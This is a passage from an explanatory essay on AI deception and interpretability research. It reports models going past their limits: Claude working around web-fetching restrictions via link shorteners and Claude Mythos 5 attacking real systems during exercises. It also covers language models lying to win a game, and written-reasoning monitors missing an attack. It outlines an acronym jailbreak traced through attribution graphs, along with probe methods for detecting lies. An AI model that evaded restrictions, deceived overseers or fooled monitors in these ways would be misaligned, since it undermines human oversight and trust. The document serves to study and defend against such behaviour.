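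Xu also thought the scenario showed an AI failing to understand the consequences of its own actions, a problem ARC already knew about. That description fits the fear of a 200-year lockup well, since the fear is a mistake. But correcting the mistake would not remove the incentive, because an AI that knew people were reading its instructions would still get results sooner if they read less carefully.

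According to Xu, most people who want a nondeceptive AI would train it to report its internal reasoning faithfully, not just penalize deceptive behavior. Soares replied that some researchers at major companies did think penalties might be enough, and that the essay was not a criticism of the reporting approach. Still, Soares expected superficial training in honest reporting to fail for a similar reason. The AI would understand its own reasoning but not care about reporting it, and it is hard to make an AI care deeply about anything in particular.

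### Making deception useless to the AI

The essay proposes two solutions. Developers could make the first premise false by building an AI whose aims would never be better served by deception. However much the AI then reasoned about whether to deceive its operators, the correct answer would be no.

Alternatively, they could make sure the AI never combines its habits in a way that leads to deception. Soares thinks the optimists are counting on this and underestimate how well they would need to understand the AI's mind. They would probably have to approve each subject it may think about, raise an alarm whenever a new combination of habits sharply improves its prospects, and have many experts review the alarms. The improvement from 12 days to 5 in the invented example would raise an alarm, but any good idea would also raise one.

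Several readers of the essay hoped that a real desire for honesty would make deception useless to the AI. The AI in the story wants to design a bacterium but merely flinches from deception. If it cared as much about honesty, it would also use its intelligence to look for ways its plans might mislead someone. One reader imagined a company whose managers refuse to break certain rules. Someone suggests describing the business as a graph, searching for the best path and hiring contractors to carry out whatever steps it contains. A manager who cares about the rules would object unless someone first checked that the steps didn't break them.

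An AI can keep two desires that sometimes conflict. Suppose it divides its effort between engineering, A, and honesty, B, and tries to maximize

log A + log B

This sum is largest when the product A × B is largest. An even split gives 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, a 90–10 split gives 0.09, and abandoning honesty gives 0, the worst possible result, so an AI with this aim has no reason to remove its desire for honesty. The example shows that such a balance can be stable, but not how to train an AI to have it.

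Punishing an AI for deception might make it want not to deceive. A person who burns a hand on a stove comes to dislike the thought of touching it, and then perhaps the thought of wanting to touch it. Skeptics reply that deception takes far more forms than touching a stove. The AI would have to investigate its blocked thoughts, as in the story, to work out what they had in common, and it might conclude that the blocks were in its way. Punishment could also teach it to avoid getting caught, or discourage it from checking whether its plans are deceptive. Defenders of the approach accept that it could fail in these ways and argue only that failure is not certain.

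Another proposal starts from the observation that deception depends on what happens in the world and does not require deceptive thoughts. Around 2000, the computer scientist Charles Ofria wanted to stop simulated organisms from evolving to reproduce faster. After each mutation, the program measured the new organism's reproduction rate in a separate test environment and deleted the organism if it reproduced faster than its parent. The organisms had no thoughts to inspect, but they evolved to stop reproducing during the test and resume afterwards. Ofria solved the problem by monitoring their reproduction outside the test.

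Unlike these organisms, an AI can predict the effects of its plans. If it cared about people not being misled, it could catch the dangerous combination itself, however harmless the steps had looked. In the laboratory, it would only need to check whether the finished schedule works by making the operators less careful. This is a good answer to the claim that a dangerous combination must go unnoticed, but it assumes that developers can give an AI the goal they choose. Under the proposal, they would look for the general form that goals take inside networks, identify a particular AI's goal and train the AI until that goal is acceptable. That would be difficult even if every goal had its own component, and some may not. Developers who could do it reliably would also have solved most of the alignment problem, of which deception is only one part.

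### Models that worked around restrictions

Current models sometimes treat a restriction as an obstacle. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) describes cases in which Claude exploited a basic software flaw, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, or reached data that required a token or a fee. In others, it used link-shortening services to get around limits in its web-fetching tool. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) quotes Anthropic's explanation that most of the cases were "persistence," in which Claude cannot complete a task as given and works around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic found minimal real-world impact and is changing its training to make such behavior less likely.

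These cases support the part of the story in which a model looks for a way around a restriction simply because the restriction blocks its task. The shortened links resemble the graph, since a short link is another description of the same page. But researchers can't tell from these actions what happened inside the model. It may have combined several harmless habits. It may instead have a single learned tendency to push past restrictions, which an auditor could perhaps find and ablate, or it may not have understood that the restriction applied. To find out, researchers would have to examine or alter the model's internal activity during these actions.

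In some more serious incidents, Claude models broke into real computer systems during security exercises that were supposed to be offline. Anthropic said in July that the models seemed to have believed the systems were simulated, because they had written this in their reasoning. In September, it revised that explanation, concluding that it should not have made such strong claims about the models' beliefs based on their written reasoning.

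Investigators reran the worst incident, which involved Claude Mythos 5, from different starting points and with edited evidence. When they made it clearer that the systems were real, the model acknowledged possible harm more often but behaved much the same. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Its internal activity provided weak evidence that its statements did not always match its internal state. The investigators found no single root cause in its training.

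The same investigation provides some evidence for the premise about detectors. Anthropic tested new monitors that read a model's written reasoning after the fact. They would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the model's reasoning described the attack as part of an exercise in a simulated environment, which led the monitors to classify the attack as harmless. These monitors read text, so their failure does not show that a detector inside the network would also fail. Other monitors, which can block a model while it is working, reliably caught this kind of behavior.

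## A forbidden word spelled out by circuits that each handled one letter

In Soares's story, the detector misses a deceptive plan because the AI has translated it into a graph. A real model's safety training once failed for a similar reason, except that a user had disguised the forbidden word. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied a jailbreak, a prompt that gets a model to do something it would normally refuse. This one partly worked on Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model that Anthropic released in October 2024.

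The user hid the name of a weapon in the first letters of ordinary words, then told the model to put the letters together and explain how to make what they spelled, without reasoning first. The model wrote the weapon's name and a sentence of instructions, then refused to go into detail. When the researchers asked directly how to make the weapon, it refused at once.

This was not scheming. The harmful aim was the user's, and the circuits that served it also handle harmless acronyms and requests.

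### How to make an attribution graph

An attribution graph shows, for one prompt, which features influenced other features and the output. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) describes how to make one.

1. Researchers train a transcoder, a relative of the sparse autoencoder that imitates what the MLPs compute. Each of its features reads the residual stream at one layer and can add to the MLP updates of that layer and all later ones. The transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku had 30 million features.
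2. They run the prompt with these features in place of the MLPs. An error term makes up for whatever the features miss, and attention patterns, which determine how much each position reads from the others, stay as they were in the original run. With these corrections, the output matches the original exactly.
3. They calculate how much each active feature contributes to each later one, which is the first feature's strength times the weight connecting the two. A feature becomes active if its contributions add up to more than its threshold.
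4. They remove the least influential features and connections, which typically leaves a tenth of the features and about 80% of the explained behavior. Then they label the remaining features and group similar ones by hand.
5. They turn groups of features up or down in the original model to see whether it responds as the graph predicts.

The threshold in the third step lets contributions interact. Two that are each too weak to activate a feature may activate it together, as in the AND unit.

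The last step is needed because the transcoder may compute the same output in a different way from the original model. When Ameisen and colleagues ran a smaller model with transcoder features and no error terms, its top next-token prediction matched the original model's only half the time, on a test that left out the easiest tokens.

### Letters that met only in the output

The graph for the weapon's name had separate groups of features for different letters. Each group combined one of the ordinary words with the instruction to take first letters, and promoted outputs with that word's first letter in the right place. Some features promoted pairs of letters. But Lindsey and colleagues found no point before the output where the model combined the results into the whole word, so nothing could activate the features for the weapon.

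The model's mistakes support this account. It almost always got the first three letters right, but had about a 10% chance of getting the ending wrong. A model that had already worked out the word would probably spell it more reliably.

A harmless example shows how separate circuits can produce a word that none of them represents. Suppose a model can output only CAT, CAR, BAT, CUT or BUS. One circuit adds 3 points to the score of every word that starts with C, another adds 3 to every word with A in the middle, and a third adds 3 to every word that ends in T. The model converts these scores into probabilities in the usual way, making each word's probability proportional to e raised to its score.

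| Circuits on | CAT | CAR | BAT | CUT | BUS | Probability of CAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 20% |
| C | 3 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 32% |
| C and A | 6 | 6 | 3 | 3 | 0 | 48% |
| C, A and T | 9 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 0 | 87% |

Each circuit alone raises the probability of CAT by 12 percentage points, but all three together raise it by 67. The circuits don't interact in CAT's score, where each adds 3 for a total of 9. The interaction appears only when the model turns scores into probabilities, and no layers remain after that step that could recognize the word.

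Checking each circuit separately would find nothing dangerous. Their labels are harmless, and amplifying one would just favor outputs with a particular letter. Ablating one while the model decoded the weapon's name would probably spoil the spelling, but it would also spoil harmless acronyms, so the result would be little evidence that the circuit was dangerous.

Models do sometimes combine information about separate letters internally. Ameisen and colleagues traced how a smaller model completed the acronym of a fictional organization, the National Digital Analytics Group. The paths for the separate letters led to features that promoted "DAG" as a whole. These features still concerned what to write next rather than what the letters stood for.

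### Why the refusal came late

When someone asks directly how to make the weapon, features for the weapon combine with features for the word "make" to activate features for making the weapon. These activate features for harmful requests, which activate features for refusal. The model then begins its reply with "I", as it usually does when it refuses.

Once the model had written out the weapon's name from the acronym, it could process the name like any other word in the text. Features for the weapon and for a request for instructions became active, but features for making the weapon did not. Lindsey and colleagues suspect that attention heads, which would normally combine the two pieces of information, failed to do so here. The two most relevant harm or refusal features reached only about 30% and 10% of the strength they had when the request was made directly.

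The model's next few words restated the request, mostly through simple copying and grammar. This put the weapon and the act of making it side by side in the model's own text, and the features for making the weapon rose to about 80% of the strength they had when the request was direct. By then the model had started a sentence that called for instructions, and it had only about a 5% chance of refusing. Once it had begun to list materials, it almost always continued to the end of the clause or sentence. At the start of the next sentence, features for harmful requests helped produce "However", and the model refused.

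The jailbreak was fragile. Replacing one of the ordinary words with another that started with the same letter made the model likely to refuse before it gave any instructions.

A model that reasons in writing before it answers may have more chances to combine the information. Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi (2025) point out in *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* that such a model can decide whether to refuse while it reasons, whereas other chat models have to decide before they begin their answer. If a reasoning model decoded the acronym in its reasoning, it could read the weapon's name before it started to answer. This would not guarantee a refusal, because in some of the models they studied, small differences in the first sentence of the reasoning could settle whether the model refused.

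### Activating the joined concept

Lindsey and colleagues tested their explanation by steering the model just after it wrote the weapon's name. They set a feature for making the weapon to ten times the strength it later reached without steering. Features for harmful requests became active, and the probability that the model would begin a refusal with "I" rose to 85%.

They also tried strengthening features for the weapon in general. At every strength they tested, the probability of refusal stayed at or below 6%, up from almost nothing, although the model sometimes refused a little earlier than it otherwise would have. The model lacked the connection between the weapon and the request to make it, and a stronger signal about the weapon could not supply that connection.

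This is good evidence that the joined concept matters, but it does not measure the interaction between the two parts. To measure that, the researchers would also have had to turn up the feature for a request for instructions, first alone and then together with the weapon feature. Ten times the natural strength is also very artificial, so the result shows that the feature can trigger a refusal, but not that its ordinary activity would have been enough.

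Here two features had to combine to prevent harm, whereas in the toy AND unit two harmless features combined to cause it. An auditor who listed the model's features would have found ones for the weapon, making the weapon, harmful requests and refusal, and might well have been reassured. But the list would not have shown that the weapon feature could be active without activating the others.

### A dangerous combination that the model detects

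The same model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, handled another combination correctly. Bleach and ammonia are common cleaning products that produce a toxic gas when mixed. The model would write an advertisement for cleaning with either product, but refused to write one that recommended both.

The refusal therefore behaves like the AND unit, with the two products as its inputs. Here the model has features for the combination itself, which represent the danger of mixing such products. They activate the features for harmful requests, which then activate the refusal.

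Lindsey and colleagues suppressed three groups of features in turn and recorded the model's most likely response.

| Features suppressed | Response |
|---|---|
| Danger of mixing the products | The model wrote the advertisement and added a warning later |
| Harmful request | The model wrote a safety notice instead of an advertisement |
| Conversation between a human and an assistant | The model warned the user immediately instead of refusing |

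In the first case, the warning appeared because the researchers had not suppressed the features on the words of the answer. When the model wrote the product names, it could detect the danger again.

A network can therefore learn a feature that represents a dangerous combination, and an auditor could find that feature and test it. Safety then depends on whether the network has learned the combinations that matter and whether their features activate in time. In the acronym case, the model did have features for making the weapon, since they were active on the direct request, but it did not combine the information soon enough to activate them.

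Lindsey and colleagues hypothesize that a model forms features for many specific kinds of harm while it learns to predict text. They think later training on conversations connects these to general features for harmful requests, which trigger refusals. They found very few refusal features when they trained transcoders only on ordinary text. If the hypothesis is right, the model's protection against dangerous mixtures depends partly on what people have written about them. Warnings about bleach and ammonia are common, but a combination that nobody has described would probably have no feature of its own.

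Evidence from other models partly supports this account. *Understanding Refusal in Language Models* (2025) reports that two openly available chat models have separate sets of features for harm and refusal, and that the harm features influence the refusal features. The jailbreaks in that study worked by suppressing refusal features, whereas in the acronym case the features that should have triggered a refusal received too little input to become fully active.

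### A refusal for a different reason

Brian Chen and Jack Lindsey described a related prompt in the April edition of Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025), a collection of preliminary results. The prompt gave the letters of the weapon's name directly instead of hiding them inside other words, and Claude 3.5 Haiku refused it immediately. The researchers had chosen it as a halfway point between the acronym and the direct request, and expected to find that the model had refused for the usual reason.

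But the graph contained no features that seemed specific to making the weapon. Features for the weapon itself connected directly to features for harmful requests, but they could not be the whole explanation. One of them was even more active on a safety question about the same weapon, and the model answered that question. When the researchers looked for other causes of the harmful-request features, they found mostly error terms, which represent the part of the computation that the transcoder failed to capture.

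The graph did lead to a useful prediction. If the request to make the weapon had little influence, the model should also refuse a harmless version. When the researchers asked how to detect the weapon instead, the model still refused, wrongly implying that the user wanted to create one. It also refused an ordinary safety question when the weapon's name was spelled out letter by letter, but answered the same question in the acronym form.

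Something about the spelling probably caused the refusals. The model may have learned in training that words spelled this way often appear in jailbreaks, but the researchers found no direct evidence for that, such as a feature for disguised text.

An auditor who saw only the first refusal would probably have concluded that the model had recognized a request to make a weapon. Refusing was right, but the model apparently did so for a reason unrelated to what made the request dangerous, so the refusal would be a poor guide to how the model handles other requests.

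A few features in the graph were also easy to mislabel. They seemed specific to making the weapon because the public collection of example texts was too narrow. With more varied texts, the researchers found that one of these features responded at least as strongly to a username containing the weapon's name and to a question about the word's slang meaning.

### What the graphs leave out

Lindsey and colleagues also used attribution graphs to study many other behaviors, including poetry, arithmetic and a hidden goal that researchers had trained into a model. They got satisfying insight from about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they published their successes. They write that even in these cases, the graphs captured only a small part of what the model was doing. The acronym case therefore shows that harmless circuits can produce a forbidden word this way, but not how often they do.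 Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) announced software that lets outside researchers make such graphs for openly available models, which could help them find out how often this happens.

Each graph explains only one output token, and the team had not scaled the method beyond prompts of about a hundred tokens. *Risk and Refusal* (2026) partly overcomes the one-token limit by merging the graphs of selected tokens into one graph for the whole response.

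Disguised language is a more serious problem for safety work because a transcoder is less likely to have learned features for unusual text, so error terms may dominate the graph. The transcoder could also have missed some trace of the weapon's name, which weakens the claim that the name was absent inside the model before the output.

The method is also better at explaining why a model did something than why it did not, because inactive features do not normally appear in the graph. To explain the missing refusal, the researchers had to compare the graph with the one for the direct request and guess which features should have been active. An auditor might not have a suitable prompt for comparison. Lindsey and colleagues conclude that if their methods found no problem in a model, this would be only weak evidence that the model is safe.

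The graphs also leave out how attention patterns form, although the supposed failure in the acronym case was a failure of attention. In one experiment, the researchers turned off the features that marked the start of a new sentence, just before the model's late refusal. With attention patterns fixed, the model still refused, usually without "However". When the researchers let the attention patterns change in response, the model kept giving the instructions. These features therefore had their main effect through the attention patterns, which the graph treats as fixed.

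Later work has made some of this visible. Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, start from the score that an attention head computes to determine how much one position reads from another. They rewrite the score as a sum over pairs of features, one at the reading position and one at the position it may read from. Apart from constants and error terms, each pair contributes

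strength of first feature × strength of second feature × weight of the pair

If either feature is off, the product is zero. The pair's entire contribution therefore comes from their interaction, and testing one feature with the other switched off cannot reveal it.

Other methods still leave out attention or only partly explain it. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) used graphs that fix attention patterns and add error terms, as the original method does. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* argues that researchers lack tools to find which features cause a head to attend to a particular token, and proposes another way to do so.

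In the November edition of Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025), researchers used the pairwise method to study wrong answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku. The model answered all 129 of their two-choice questions correctly. When they put a statement of harmful intent before each question, its accuracy fell to 48.1%, about chance. In most cases, a feature for correct answers was still more active on the right option, so the model apparently still had the information.

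The researchers traced the errors to attention heads that normally pick out the right answer. A feature for refusing and offering an alternative combined with features for harmful content to lower these heads' attention scores, so the heads often picked the wrong answer. Suppressing the refusal feature alone restored accuracy to 93%, so ablating it on these questions would have revealed its role. Suppressing the harm feature on the correct answer did not reliably help, possibly because the model represents harm in several places. An auditor who tested only the harm feature could have wrongly cleared it. The refusal feature also interacted with error terms in ways the researchers could not fully explain.

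## Lies told while the "deception" features stay quiet

While Claude 3.5 Haiku spelled out the forbidden word, its features for making the weapon stayed inactive. *The Secret Agenda* (DeLeeuw, Sharma and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar result in models that lied to win a game. Most of the features labeled as deception did not activate during the lies, and turning such features down did not stop the lying.

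An auditor who watched only those features would have missed the lies. There are at least two simpler explanations for the lies than combinations of harmless features. Researchers who train probes have also found that many lies are detectable in a model's activity, even if no labeled feature reveals them.

### A game that rewards lying

The game adapts Secret Hitler, a party game with secret teams. Three players are Liberals and two are Fascists, and the Fascists win immediately if the others elect the Fascist Leader president. The model plays the Leader. The researchers scripted the first five rounds, so the model makes its first decision in round six, when it is a candidate and two players demand to know its team. An honest answer would probably lose the game. A rule forbids lying in speeches, but nobody enforces it, and a new president can pardon liars. The prompt begins with an instruction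 to play ruthlessly to win.

All 38 models lied at least once. Grok 3 lied least often, in 2 of 10 trials, while GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 lied every time. These rates are rough because DeLeeuw and colleagues ran only 2 to 30 trials per model. All six models that played a version with snails and slugs also lied, so politics was not the cause. In a version with teams called Truthers and Liars, however, Claude 3.7 Sonnet declared itself a Liar.

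Some models planned the lie in their written reasoning. Gemini 2.5 Pro, for example, wrote that claiming to be a Liberal was safest because the system couldn't check. This fits the definition of strategic deception, although the prompt supplied the aim and the other players existed only as text. The experiment shows that models will lie when told to win at all costs, but not how often they lie without that instruction.

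### Silent features and failed steering

DeLeeuw and colleagues examined the internals of two models that have public sparse autoencoders. In Google's Gemma 2, they searched the feature labels for words such as "deception" and "falsehood" and checked which of those features activated when the model lied. The features labeled "deception and betrayal", "deception and manipulation", "falsehoods in political speech" and "misinformation in news contexts" were inactive in most examples, and only a feature for secrecy activated reliably.

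The researchers tested steering in Llama 3.3 70B, using a tool that sets a feature anywhere from −1 (fully suppressed) to +1 (as strong as possible). They steered more than 100 features related to deception, concealment and identity, but the model playing the slug leader still claimed to be a snail. Setting a feature for "tactical deception and misdirection methods" to either extreme did not prevent the lie. Steering did work for topics. When they suppressed a feature for bananas, the model stopped mentioning them.

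The appendix by DeLeeuw and colleagues lists a few exceptions. Turning up the feature "People falling for deception or trickery" made the model lie on prompts it otherwise answered honestly, so that feature was sufficient for some lies but not necessary for the lies in the game. Suppressing three features together occasionally prevented a lie, which resembles the redundancy in the toy OR gate. But it also made the text far less coherent, and a model can't lie convincingly if it can't write sensibly. DeLeeuw and colleagues acknowledge that features for lying may be so entangled with playing the game that removing them breaks both.

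They report whether the lies continued under steering, not how often, so they could have missed a feature that made lying somewhat rarer.

### The insider-trading comparison

A second experiment was more encouraging. DeLeeuw and colleagues gave a Llama model 149 prompts about trading on inside information and sorted its responses by whether it made the trade, found a trade without making it, or refused. This time they ignored the features' labels, averaged the activity of about 65,000 features over each group, and plotted the responses. Trades and refusals formed separate clusters, as they also did with a smaller Llama model.

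This shows that unlabeled activity, taken together, can distinguish kinds of response, but not that it can reveal lies. A model that makes an illegal trade is not necessarily lying, and it also writes different words from a model that refuses. In the smaller model, the features that best separated the groups had labels such as "Securities market regulation" and "Trade execution code patterns", so they may have reflected only what the responses were about. With 65,000 features and 149 prompts, some features would also separate the groups by chance, and the researchers did not test their selection on new prompts.

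### Three explanations for a silent feature

The labels may be wrong. A feature labeled "deception and betrayal" may respond to stories about betrayal, while a liar in the game talks about trust and transparency. This is plausible because Arad and colleagues found that the same feature rarely both detects a concept and causes the model to express it. Another feature could cause the lie but have a label that nobody thought to search for.

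Alternatively, the autoencoder may have missed the right feature. A signal for lying could be in the part of the network's activity that the autoencoder fails to reconstruct.

Finally, the lie may have no dedicated feature and could instead come from features for the model's own role, the other players' beliefs, the aim of winning and the style of a campaign speech, acting together. As discussed earlier, an intention may depend on several variables or on no particular set of them. Some deception may still have dedicated features, since auditors have found individual features for one hidden objective.

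Only this last explanation supports the claim that danger can come from harmless parts. If the labels are wrong or the autoencoder missed a feature, the network contains a dangerous component, and better tools could find it. Even a lie without its own feature might involve no interaction, because the lie could be the sum of many small contributions.

An experiment could distinguish the explanations by varying both the player's team and what the player says.

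| | Says "I am a Liberal" | Says "I am a Fascist" |
|---|---|---|
| Player is a Liberal | true | lie |
| Player is a Fascist | lie | true |

A lie here is a mismatch between a player's team and what the player says about it. A detector that only recognizes Fascists, or only recognizes the words "I am a Liberal", would be right in only two of the four combinations of team and statement. Researchers could make a model play all four combinations many times, find what separates lies from true statements in half of the games, and test it on the other half. They could then suppress whatever they found.

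| Explanation | What separates lies from true statements | What stops the lies |
|---|---|---|
| The labels are wrong | One autoencoder feature with an unexpected label | Suppressing that feature |
| The autoencoder missed the feature | A direction in the raw activity, but no set of autoencoder features | Removing that direction |
| No feature is dedicated to lying | Several features together, but none alone | Suppressing several features together |

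The researchers would also have to check that the model still played sensibly, and that suppressing random features did not have the same effect. They would also need to suppress each feature separately to find out whether the features interact. DeLeeuw and colleagues did none of this, so their results are compatible with all three explanations.

### How researchers train and score a probe

Work on probes provides some of the missing evidence, since a probe can use all of a model's activity instead of one feature. A linear probe gives each reply a score:

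score = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + b

The h's are the model's activations at one layer, usually averaged over the tokens of the reply. Training on examples of lies and honest replies adjusts the weights w and the constant b until the lies tend to score higher.

In *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) train a probe using a common method that Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues introduced in 2025. They take a simple statement, such as one about the blue whale being the largest mammal, and present it as the model's own reply. They make two copies, one with instructions to pretend to be an honest person and the other with instructions to pretend to be a deceptive person. They leave out the last five tokens, so the probe is trained on "The blue whale is the", which is not yet true or false. These words are identical in both copies, so the probe can learn only from the effect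 of the instructions.

Researchers usually report a probe's AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen lie scores higher than a randomly chosen honest reply. If two lies score 0.9 and 0.6 and two honest replies score 0.7 and 0.2, the lie scores higher in three of the four pairs, so the AUC is 0.75. Guessing gives 0.5, and a probe below 0.5 tends to rank honest replies above lies.

A monitor also needs a cutoff above which it raises an alarm, and a probe that ranks lies well can still be useless at a strict cutoff. Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Lies*, tested a probe with an AUC of 0.936 on a set of 139 lies. When they set the cutoff so that 1% of replies to ordinary instructions would raise an alarm, the probe caught none of the lies.

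### Probes that work on one kind of lie

The main test of such detectors is Liars' Bench, which Kretschmar and colleagues published in 2025. It contains 72,863 lies and honest replies written by four openly available models. A false statement counts as a lie if the model consistently asserts the opposite when it has no reason to lie. Al Zami and colleagues list these AUCs for the benchmark's standard probe on Llama 3.3 70B:

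| What the model lies about | AUC |
|---|---|
| Itself, in a game where it has to convince the user | 1.00 |
| Facts, when told to deceive | 0.95 |
| Insider trading | 0.93 |
| Whether it knows the user's gender, after training to keep this secret | 0.45 |
| The answer to a hazardous multiple-choice question | 0.41 |
| Whether it knows the answer to a hazardous question | 0.12 |

The last result is much worse than guessing. *Beyond Liars' Bench* (Moustafa, Feser and Mai, 2026) found the same reversal in another model, Mistral Small, where an ordinary probe scored 0.13 to 0.14. But a probe trained on half of this dataset, using the model's activity after it was asked whether it had been deceptive, scored about 0.95 on the other half. The model's activity did distinguish these lies from honest replies, but the ordinary probe used a pattern learned from other lies, which tended to give the wrong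 answer here.

Natarajan and colleagues tried to improve the probe by changing the instructions in its training data. They trained 2,000 probes on Gemma 2 9B and found that the choice of instructions explained 70.6% of the variation in performance, far more than the choice of layer or facts. They then wrote instructions for 16 kinds of deception, such as bluffing, concealment and lying under pressure, and tested the probes on ten datasets. The standard probe had an average AUC of 0.689. The best single replacement raised it by 0.032, and choosing the best specialized probe for each dataset raised it by 0.108. On one dataset of lies under pressure, the AUC rose from 0.374 to 0.697.

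The larger gain is partly due to hindsight, because the researchers chose each probe after seeing its results. They therefore also generated new examples of each kind of deception. The probe meant for each kind beat the standard probe in 12 of 16 cases but was among the three best probes in only 8. Some specialized probes also detected many other kinds of deception, so they may partly measure a general intent to deceive.

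Yoo and Skapars (2026), in *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, looked for the part of a probe's signal that does transfer. They trained probes on role-playing lies in a small Llama model, then tested them on reports by a simulated insider trader and on sandbagging, which means deliberately performing badly on a test. They first rewrote the activity in terms of its principal components, the directions along which it varies most. A search through the top 100 components found small sets that transferred well:

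| Test | Probe on all activity | Probe on selected components |
|---|---|---|
| Insider-trading report | 0.706 | 0.929 |
| Sandbagging | 0.606 | 0.832 |

These sets contained about 15 components each, though 8 were enough for an easier test. The search chose the components using labeled lies from the test data, which a monitor facing an unknown kind of lie would not have. When a language model instead chose components based on descriptions of what activated them, the AUCs were 0.881 and 0.662. Yoo and Skapars did not remove the components from the model to see whether its behavior depended on them.

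### Testing models that know they are lying

A probe can only detect a lie if the model is lying. Researchers often test detectors on models trained to say something false, but such a model may have come to believe the falsehood or learned to repeat it without any belief about it. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026) addresses this by using 13 models that reason in writing before they answer and keeping only replies in which the written reasoning showed the hidden belief. One model, for example, used feminine word forms when translating the user's sentences into French, but denied knowing the user's gender.

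Cooney and colleagues report balanced accuracy, the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest replies cleared. Guessing gives 0.5. A Goldowsky-Dill probe scored 0.85 on lies that models told because a prompt instructed or pressured them to, but 0.52 on the models trained to lie. A new probe uses the model's activity while the model answers "did you lie?", and its score fell less, from 0.81 to 0.65. A language model that read the written reasoning scored 0.82, but it had an advantage because the researchers had selected lies visible in the reasoning.

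They also found that the code Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues released set the cutoff incorrectly. The original paper reported that its probe caught at least 96% of lies at a false-alarm rate of 1%. With the correct cutoff, it caught 73.2%.

### A perfect score on small tests

Nyoma (2026), in *Rift*, reports much better results with a measure that needs no labeled lies. The activity at one layer forms a table with one row per token, and its singular values show how strongly the table varies along each of its main directions. Nyoma calculates

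residual rank = 1 − (sum of the 8 largest singular values) / (sum of all singular values)

A high value means the activity is spread over many directions. Nyoma expected lies to score higher because the model has to represent both the truth and the lie.

The experiment used GPT-2 models trained to answer correctly unless a trigger word appeared, and control models that had learned only the wrong answers. Lies after the trigger scored 0.165 in the smaller model, while the same wrong answers from the control scored 0.077. In three modern chat models told to lie as part of a story, the lie scored higher than the honest answer to the same question in all 92 pairs. The same was true in all 35 pairs from a bluffing game in which two of the models invented their own lies.

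However, the trigger also lengthens the prompt, and this measure is very sensitive to length when prompts are short. If all singular values were equal, a nine-token prompt would score 0.11 and a ten-token prompt 0.20. In one of the chat models, Nyoma lengthened the honest prompts to match, and all 20 lies still scored higher. But the padding was a repeated "Note:", which probably adds less variety than instructions for a story.

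Nyoma also trained a linear probe on lies about geography, and it perfectly detected lies about science and history. The tests used only 12 facts per subject. All the lies also followed the same role-play template, so the probe may have recognized the template rather than the lying, as Nyoma acknowledges.

### One signal, several signals or a role

Some of the evidence for a shared signal comes from probes trained on many kinds of lie at once. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) trained probes on five kinds of true and false statements, including scientific facts, logic and fiction. Each probe worked well on the other four kinds but scored only about 0.55, little better than chance, on sycophantic lies, in which a model changes its answer to agree with the user. A probe trained on all the kinds together worked on all of them. Ying and colleagues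 conclude that shared and specific signals coexist. After removing four shared directions from the model's activity, they could still train probes that each detected one kind of falsehood but were near chance on the rest.

The joint probe's success is weaker evidence for a shared signal than it seems. Suppose one direction, s₁, is active only during sycophantic lies and another, s₂, only during factual lies. A probe that calculates s₁ + s₂ detects both kinds of lie, even though they share no signal inside the model.

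Several results suggest that probes partly detect role-playing rather than lying. Natarajan and colleagues found that the standard probe often flagged harmless fiction. It also flagged a truthful answer from a model told to play a Boeing spokesperson and protect the company's reputation. Cooney and colleagues point out that a model playing a role may sincerely adopt the role's false beliefs, in which case it isn't lying by their definition.

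Al Zami and colleagues had models play deceptive characters, such as a spin doctor, and honest ones, such as a fact checker. They then subtracted the models' average activity in the honest roles from their average activity in the deceptive ones. In Llama 3.3 70B, the resulting direction had an average AUC of 0.899 on five Liars' Bench datasets, compared with 0.778 for an ordinary probe at the same layer. Adding this direction to the model's activity also made the model less likely to reveal a damaging fact, while adding random directions did not.

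But the role direction largely tracked the wording of the reply. In the dataset about hazardous questions, most of the lies were denials of knowledge, and a rule that flagged every denial had an AUC of 0.916 without using the model's internals. Al Zami and colleagues then compared 78 lies and 112 honest replies that all read "I do not know the answer." The role direction scored 0.721, no better than the best random directions, while a direction based on whether the model knows the answer scored 0.793. The knowledge direction also worked on Mistral and narrowly on Qwen, but not on Gemma. It may partly have detected the topic, because the lies and honest replies answered different questions.

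Several overlapping signals explain these results better than a single signal of lying does. Some reflect the role a model has been given, and others reflect what it knows. The models in *The Secret Agenda* were also playing a role, in a game where players expect each other to bluff. The deception features may have stayed quiet because the models processed the lie as an ordinary move. If so, we could learn little from this result about a model that deceives its developers.

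### Did the autoencoder lose the signal?

Moustafa and colleagues tested whether autoencoders lose information about lying. They trained the same kinds of probe on the raw activity of Gemma 2 27B and on 131,072 autoencoder features from the same layer. When they trained and tested on the same kind of lie, the two sets of probes gave almost identical results.

| Dataset | Raw activity | Autoencoder features |
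|---|---|---|
| Convincing the user in a game | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| Keeping the user's gender secret | 0.77 | 0.78 |
| Hazardous multiple-choice questions | 0.61 | 0.61 |
| Denying hazardous knowledge | 0.79 | 0.76 |

For these lies, the autoencoder kept nearly all the information the probe could use. This makes a missing feature a less likely explanation for why the "deception" features stayed quiet in *The Secret Agenda*. It is still possible, because that paper studied a different kind of lie and its Gemma autoencoder had only about 16,000 features.

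The same study offers limited evidence on interactions. One of its probes used products of pairs of activity values as well as the values themselves. Unlike a linear probe, this probe could recognize a mismatch between a player's team and statement even if the model represented the team and the statement but not the mismatch itself. It did not consistently beat the linear probe, so the study found no sign that pairs hold important extra information. But it could have missed a real interaction, because the main training set had only 1,000 examples and contained different kinds of lie from the tests.

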